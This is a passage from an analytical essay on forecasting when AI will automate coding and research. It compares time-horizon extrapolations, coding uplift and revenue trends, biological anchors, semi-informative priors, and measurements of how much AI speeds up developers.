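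Lifland and Jurkovic also divided their probability between three shapes for the trend. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in subexponential growth, each takes 10% more. Lifland gave these shapes 45%, 45% and 10% respectively, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows how many months after March 2025 the trend would reach three horizons under each shape, counting 167 hours as a work-month and 2,000 as a work-year.

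| Required horizon | Doublings | Each takes 10% more time | All take the same time | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9.4 | 65 | 42 | 28 |
| Ten work-years | 16.3 | 168 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 work-years | 23.2 | 366 | 104 | 41 |

If the milestone requires a one-month horizon, the trend reaches it in September 2028 if the doubling time stays constant, and in July 2027 if it shrinks. If it requires a ten-year horizon, those dates become April 2031 and April 2028. The dates also depend on the length of the doubling time. With exponential growth, Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts a one-month horizon 23 to 84 months away.

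Their simulation drew all of these at random, then adjusted for cost and speed, unreleased models and AI's help with research, much as the benchmarks-and-gaps model does. The two forecasters' median requirements differed eightyfold, but in April 2025 the simulation produced a median of 2027 for both.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The right-hand column of the table shows why the requirement mattered so little. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

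4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However many doublings there are, the total never reaches 45 months. The curve therefore passes every horizon, however long, by December 2028. Solving for the horizon after *t* months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6)

which grows without limit as *t* approaches 45 and has no meaningful value afterwards. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, the answer was a complex number.

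The central point of titotal's critique of the time-horizon model was that, on the superexponential curve, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each successive doubling time shrinks. The current horizon and the horizon required for a superhuman coder don't affect that date. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before 2029. A Reddit user who changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

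titotal accepted that a formula which eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation over a few years, but thought that one with such strong consequences needed strong evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument was that for people, getting from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than getting from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. With 21 working days in a month, their curve makes the later step take about 63% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubted this even for people, since a week's job may need only tutorials and copied code while a year's job needs experience, and doubted it more for AI, which learns from examples that are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones.

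Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster growth since 2024 as evidence for their curve. titotal replied that a single speedup fits a switch to a faster exponential just as well. METR had warned that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost. Another of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. That makes recent growth look faster than it was, so if anything it counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

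He also made larger changes. The original simulation had treated the 10% as known, and he made it uncertain. In May 2025 his median from the time-horizon model moved from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had conceded much of the general point, saying that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about the shape could lead to vastly different dates.

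Lifland kept the idea of superexponential growth, and there is a good argument for it. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. If AI ever becomes that capable, its horizon will be infinite after a finite amount of progress, so the doublings must get faster at some point. In Lifland and Jurkovic's curve, they get faster from the first doubling, in spring 2025. That timing needs separate evidence, because the argument doesn't establish when the speedup begins.

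The limited evidence points mildly the other way. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they get longer for people. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Elsewhere, each doubling of length adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. The paper therefore found no sign that each doubling above half an hour is easier than the one before, although there are few tasks of many hours and METR estimated most of their lengths.

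The early data could settle little about the shape of the trend. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. The exponential and superexponential columns both imply about 32 minutes at that point, five months after the start, so the result gave almost no evidence for one over the other, although another reader called it strong evidence against the superexponential curve. It did count against the line on a graph in *AI 2027*, which that reader put at four hours for the end of 2025, but the median inputs give only about 70 minutes for that date.

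Starting from a 50% horizon of one hour in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22 hours by November 2026, and the shrinking doubling time gives 48 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is closer to the exponential curve. But the change of tasks could account for much of the difference, so it's too early to rule out either curve.

### Coding uplift and revenue

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project previously called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In August 2026, the project added two other trends and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

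Coding uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the software engineers at an AI company. (Estimates of it come from staff surveys, experiments and judgement, and vary widely.) An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

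This extrapolation is much shorter than the one from time horizons, which needs 9 to 23 doublings under Lifland's interval, so the assumed shape of the trend matters less. If each doubling of the gain took 10% less time than the one before, Kokotajlo's 21 months would fall only to 18. The milestone is also easier to place on the trend. The project's full model gives an uplift of 32 at AC in the median case, but Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because the model leaves out AI's ability to do coding in less efficient ways than people would. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

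| Change | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 |

Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The formula is very sensitive at the low end. Raising the uplift from 1.04 to 1.2, a difference few engineers would notice in their own work, increases the gain fivefold and moves the date by almost a year.

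The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the same surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but Kokotajlo points out that a constant exaggeration would leave the growth rate about the same, and only a growing one would seriously distort the estimate. He still used a doubling time of five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower.

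The other new trend is the revenue of the leading AI developer. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when an Automated Coder arrives, then extend the trend to that amount. They expected growth to slow soon from tenfold a year and used a median of fivefold to sevenfold. For example, if the milestone corresponded to 30 times current revenue, reaching it would take about 23 months at sixfold annual growth and about 18 months at tenfold.

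Companies report revenue, so forecasters don't have to estimate it from surveys. But revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than a time horizon. It also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power the company uses to serve customers. A company could double its revenue by selling an existing model to more firms, without getting any closer to automating its own engineers' work.

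### Three methods and the same forecasters

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results first, and took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

Agreement between estimates justifies more confidence when their methods could have gone wrong independently. If three estimates have equally large and independent errors, their average has a typical error 42% smaller than that of any one of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. Estimates with correlated errors also tend to agree even when all of them are wrong, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether the errors are independent.

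The agreement between the methods deserves some weight because they use different data. A mistake in METR's tasks, for example, would not affect company revenue. But the same person chose the required time horizon, the uplift at AC and the revenue at AC, none of which can be measured yet. Someone who expects the milestone in about two years may lean towards figures that fit. The project admitted that its authors might have been subconsciously biased in this way, although they tried not to look at the results. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift inputs.

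All three methods also feed into the same model. Each trend helps set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using one set of assumptions about computing power, research staff and AI's help with research. If computing power grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early. A better test would have people who disagree about timelines choose the inputs for each method separately.

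Brendan Halstead, a co-author, used the same model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60% to allow for unknown problems. The group's dates also soon changed, despite the agreement. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. That was earlier than the May 2028 date Kokotajlo's simple calculation had given for automated coding.

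### Tasks that are hard to check

Choosing a different curve cannot fix the feedback problem that Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed about. That problem also affects time horizons, because METR has mostly measured tasks that a computer can score.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating their original tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was new or its surroundings changed while the AI worked. Among tasks of similar length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. This is encouraging for the method, because a constant handicap only delays the milestone. However, all of these tasks were scored automatically, so even the messiest were tidy compared with ordinary work. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

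More recent growth may not transfer as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures of ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. A forecaster who extends the 3.6-month doubling time to all of AI research assumes that the rest of that research is speeding up too.

AI's time horizon can depend heavily on how easy the tasks are to check. Writing for Redwood Research in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He thought a factor well above 100 was plausible, though he had expected about four. Using a fairly simple setup he had built, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two very large programming projects. The code was poor,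 but one project worked well enough to rival a commercial product in some respects.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write a set of tests and keep improving its program against them. When the tests expose a bad decision, the AI tries again. He thinks horizons on such tasks have already begun to grow superexponentially, because recovering from mistakes matters more than avoiding them. His figures are impressions from a handful of projects, but if he's right, they are the best example so far of the superexponential curve that titotal criticised.

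He got much less from the same setup on an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, where the agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. He also guessed that horizons on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. METR (2026) saw a similar contrast in a newer model, judging in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

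Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap in company data. He compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own work with the horizons he would expect from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's reported ones and 41 times longer than Google's. Judging by his figures, the companies' models could do tasks of only about 10 minutes at 80% reliability.

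Naam's expected horizons are reconstructions, not METR measurements. An 80% threshold is also a strict standard for real work. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to AI, such as missing information, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Greenblatt's guess was for 50% success, so the two can't be compared directly. Even so, these problems probably don't fully explain the factor of 33.

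If the gap between METR's tasks and company work stays constant, a forecast can account for it by adding a fixed delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, that delay is about four to six months for Greenblatt's factor of two or three, and about 18 months for Naam's factor of 33. A growing gap would delay the forecast more, because horizons on real work would take longer to double, and the delay would increase with each further doubling. Greenblatt saw no sign in the spring that the gap was growing quickly. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam's evidence covers only four months at one company, but unlike Greenblatt's, it is direct evidence about the kind of work an Automated Coder would have to do.

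## Forecasts from computing power and from past technologies

Before METR measured time horizons, forecasters had no good trend in AI's abilities that they could extrapolate to a milestone. Two methods from that period don't need one. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. The second is based on how long comparable projects have taken, without considering how AI works.

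### The price of a brain-sized model

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, presented the best-known forecast of the first kind, the "biological anchors" model. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used biology to guess how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Each guess is an anchor:

- **Lifetime:** the operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴.
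- **Neural network:** the operations needed to train a network about as powerful as a brain, from roughly 10²⁹ to beyond 10³⁶.
- **Genome:** a similar calculation for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution:** the operations performed by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹.

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, so the anchors ranged from ten times to a billion billion times that amount.

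The neural-network anchors carried the most weight. They multiply three numbers:

training computation = operations per second of thought × seconds per training example × number of examples

At 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ examples, close to Cotra's central figures, training takes 10²⁹ operations if each example lasts a second, as when a language model predicts the next word. If the AI must work for an hour before it learns whether it did well, the total is about 4 × 10³², and if it must work for a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra did not know which length was right, so she used short, medium and long versions. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of her probability over all the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that every one was far too low.

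Three further inputs turn a requirement into a date: what developers will spend on a training run, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much better algorithms reduce the requirement. Training becomes affordable when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic improvement since 2020 ≥ the requirement with 2020 methods

The left side is effective compute with 2020 as the base year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the model gave a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she now thought AI could transform the world by automating AI research first, without being able to do nearly every remote job.

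### One wrong growth rate

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared the model's inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra's estimates of spending growth and falling hardware prices were close. She made a smaller error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs, and a larger one by expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200%. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

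Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 70% a year. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's than on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

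The error compounds because the ratio of the true efficiency of algorithms to the forecast grew each year by a factor of 3.0/1.3, or about 2.3. After six years the forecast was too low by a factor of 150, and after ten it would be too low by a factor of over 4,000.

For a fixed requirement, the waiting time is

years = log(requirement / computation used in 2020) / log(growth per year)

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table shows when effective compute would close that gap, counting from mid-2020. Developers' spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and Cotra's model included a slowdown. The last column roughly approximates that slowdown by stopping spending growth after 15 years while hardware keeps improving by 32% a year.

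| Growth rates used | Growth per year | Date with steady growth | Date if spending levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 2042 | 2051 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7× | 2038 | 2043 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 2033 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 2032 | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by nine years with steady growth and by about 18 years if spending levels off. The shift is larger in the second case because, at Cotra's rates, several orders of magnitude remain when spending levels off, and covering them takes a long time. Developers would already have closed the gap by then at the corrected rate.

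An error in a starting level changes a forecast much less. Cotra found in 2022 that her figure for operations per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would make up that difference in less than two years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would do so in about one.

A forecaster could have allowed for this mistake without knowing the right answer. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) criticised the model for using single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices, even though it used a range for the computing power required. With a range of plausible growth rates as well, the model would have put the probability of transformative AI by 2031 above its estimate of 10%.

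Alexander also reports that an analyst, John Crox, put the corrected growth rates into a later version of the model and got 2030. That version, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, added AI's help with research. But the growth rates alone moved its date for full economic automation only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, on the assumption that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. So the 2030 date doesn't show that the original requirement was right.

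Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The MIRI estimate is for how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls, whereas a forecast of first arrival needs the rate of progress at the frontier. Using the wrong rate would greatly change the forecast, because twentyfold annual progress since 2020, with computing power growing as it did, would have closed the twelve-order-of-magnitude gap by the end of 2026.

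### Whether biology can supply the requirement

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at that level of knowledge. In his view, only the first can be charted reliably. Biology provides a rough estimate of the computing power evolution needed, but engineers work so differently that the estimate is almost useless for predicting what they will need.

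Yudkowsky compared the biological anchors to an argument from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI should have arrived when computers could draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

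He also had a precedent in a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that the anchors are meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. Once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone will probably either do so or have already found a cheaper way. The estimate is therefore a soft upper limit, and a new kind of AI would only make the true date earlier. Karnofsky also defended Moravec, whose forecast of AI between 2010 and 2020 was far better than the common assumption in 1988 that AI was not near.

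An upper limit of this sort holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3. That now looks too pessimistic, because leading models complete software tasks that take people a day. These models are still based on the same design, though developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

But in his reply, Karnofsky defends a weaker claim than the one Cotra published. Cotra recommended reading her report's results as a rough central estimate, neither conservative nor aggressive. A median of 2052, with only a 10% chance by 2031, implies that transformative AI in 2030 is unlikely. The bounding argument doesn't support that conclusion, because an upper limit around 2052 is compatible with transformative AI in 2030.

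Yudkowsky's most successful objection was narrower and concerned the model's rate of algorithmic progress. He pointed out that if better algorithms halve the computation required only every two or three years, programmers with the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players a decade later. He found this unbelievable, and the model's slow rate turned out to be its largest error.

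The critics also objected to combining the anchors. In the evolution anchor, nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* takes this as a sign that the method had become detached from its subject, and argues that averaging several ungrounded guesses hides the problem. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This means the median depends little on the nematode estimate, but that middle anchor still needs its own evidence.

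Alexander cites METR as evidence for it. He says AI can already do tasks that take people seconds, so the anchor with the shortest horizon must be too low. He confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of task that a trained AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of each example the AI learns from. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now do work that takes people hours, which suggests that short examples teach models more than Cotra expected in 2020. If so, the compute requirement is towards the low end of her range. For 32-second examples, her average for the short version, the requirement is about 3 × 10³⁰, which effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would reach around the end of 2027.

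That is close to some current forecasts, but the agreement is weak evidence. Assuming training examples of a few hours instead of 32 seconds moves the date by about three years, and nobody can check the requirement until an AI meets it. Faster growth makes this choice less important. Going from one-second to one-year examples raises the computing requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude, which takes over 13 years to reach at Cotra's growth rate and about seven at the corrected one.

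Later models have kept this structure but no longer base the requirement on biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases it on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training computation and its errors. The AI Futures Project bases its requirement on time horizons and the other trends described in the previous section.

### Sixty-four years without success

In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary opponent insists that the brain's computation at least provides a base rate. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from similar enough cases, and that evolution and engineering are not similar. Forecasters who take the outside view look for better cases by putting the project in a reference class, a group of comparable past projects, and starting from how those turned out.

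The simplest version uses only how long AI research has gone without producing AGI. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson described a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and then learned only, once a year, that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should have believed by the end of 2020 about when AGI would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

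The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 was

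65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its estimates are still too high after 64 years without AGI.

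### Choosing the class and the start date

Davidson kept the rule's structure but let the forecaster choose the first year's chance of success. He called the result a "semi-informative prior". If that chance is 1/*N*, then with his usual setting for how quickly failures lower it, the chance of success within *k* years, after *n* failures, is

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With *N* at 300, the chance falls to 16/379, or 4.2%.

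Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*, and considered all four arguments fairly weak. The right-hand column applies the formula to each.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | At least 0.5%; 4% or 12% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
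| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |
| Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 9% or 4% |

He trusted the first class most, because AI researchers are explicitly trying to build AGI. But that class contains the projects people remember, which tend to be the successes. The best data concern mathematical conjectures, which he thought the least like AGI. Forecasters often face this trade-off between good data and similarity, because close matches to something unprecedented are hard to find.

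The start date also matters because it determines how many years without AGI count as failures. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if the count starts in 1956. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 12%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to turn reasoning into a system of symbols, gives 3.3%, and starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.2%. The last calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by technological progress or economic growth, the probability rose to between 4% and 5%.

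Davidson also counted attempts by growth in research labour and in the computation used to train the largest systems. These versions gave central estimates of 8% and 15% for the chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4% when he counted calendar years. The estimates were higher because both inputs were growing quickly, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain an unusually large share of all the attempts ever made. After combining these versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

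### How far such a prior can go

A range that wide doesn't establish when AGI will arrive, but it can help identify overconfident forecasts. In Davidson's framework, decades of failure are weaker evidence that AGI is far off than many people think. Anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must be relying mostly on a belief that, when research began, it was already likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. They may have good reasons for that belief, but those reasons have to come from something other than the failures.

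The framework also reveals excessive optimism about the early years. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* considers someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. Because the rule made early success so likely, 64 years without AGI raise the probability that it is impossible above 90% and leave less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen only to 29%.

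As a forecast, though, the prior leaves out almost everything people have learned about AI. Davidson pointed out that it ignores how far current systems are from AGI and how fast they are improving, which he said made its near-term probabilities too high in 2021. The prior is also too coarse to distinguish nearby milestones, because the judgements behind a first-year chance of 1/300 would hardly change if the question were about an Automated Coder instead of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

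The prior has barely changed since 2020. With *N* at 300, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the following year from 1/364 to 1/370, so the isolated forecaster would have become very slightly more sceptical. Over roughly the same period, the best AI's 50% time horizon went from seconds to about a day. Someone who saw the systems, and judged their progress 20 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't, would have raised their probability of AGI by that date from 8% to 63%.

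## How much AI already speeds up AI research

How much AI already helps its developers is a more direct clue to how close it is to automating research than the decades without AGI, which reveal little about this. Forecast dates can depend heavily on the size of that help. In Kokotajlo's calculation for the Automated Coder, raising the current coding uplift from 1.04 to 4 brought the milestone 31 months closer. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a twelvefold speedup, partly because they measure different things.

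### Code, coders, researchers and progress

Someone who says that AI makes research "four times faster" could mean any of these:

- Code output: people produce four times as much code as before.
- Coding uplift: they finish the same coding work in a quarter of the time.
- Researcher uplift: each person gets four times as much research done, counting everything the job involves.
- Progress multiplier: AI improves four times as fast as it would if no AI helped.

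Coding uplift and researcher uplift are both forms of labour uplift, which concerns people's productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold researcher uplift as one where a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but a technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

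The four numbers can differ widely at the same company because some of the extra code may be of little use, researchers do much besides coding, and AI progress also depends on computing power.

### The bottleneck formula

If coding takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the coding takes *f*/*s* of the old total and everything else still takes 1 − *f*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the general form of the formula used earlier for a hundredfold coding speedup:

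speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *f*). If coding is half the work, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Infinitely fast coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
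| 95% | 1.90 | 5.93 | 20 |

In the 50% row, an eightfold coding uplift gives most of the speedup possible from faster coding. Coding then takes only 11% of the researcher's time, so any further large speedup requires making the other work faster.

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else, but researchers can change the mix. One at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If the extra experiments are worth running, the true speedup can exceed the formula's limit.

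### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant because many later estimates of AI speedup come from asking people how much faster they feel.

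METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

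A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks that AI greatly shortens. Suppose a developer has nine five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5% and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to about 45, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

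Even a perfect version of this trial would measure only how much AI speeds up coding, and for open-source developers rather than AI companies. It would not show what the developers did with the time they saved.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic asks its employees how much AI speeds up their work, and their estimates have risen quickly. *wunan's shortform* quotes a comment on an earlier survey in which heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, though the commenter suspected these numbers were inflated. By spring 2026 the typical answer was about 4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October staff estimated an average uplift of about 12 from the company's most capable internal model. The October figure comes from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

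METR had already criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to support its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

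Company surveys can err in either direction. People who overestimate their own speedup push the result up, while counting a blank as a "no" makes the model look less capable than the answers justify. It would therefore be a mistake to correct all such surveys by dividing by a fixed number.

Kokotajlo pointed out that exaggeration seriously distorts the growth in these answers only if the exaggeration is growing too. It could be, because as AI takes over more of a job, people have to imagine doing by hand work that they have not done that way for months.

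### Eight times the code

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the widely quoted figure that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated from this figure that researcher uplift was probably above 2, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

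The eightfold rise in code output would be impossible if the mix of coding and other work were fixed, as the bottleneck formula assumes. If coding took half of people's time and every project needed as much code as before, code output could at most double, like everything else. So either some of the extra code is unnecessary, or researchers have changed how they work.

Kwa started with a standard economic model in which code and other work can partly replace each other. If a fraction *β* of working time went on coding before AI, and code output has risen *M*-fold, then

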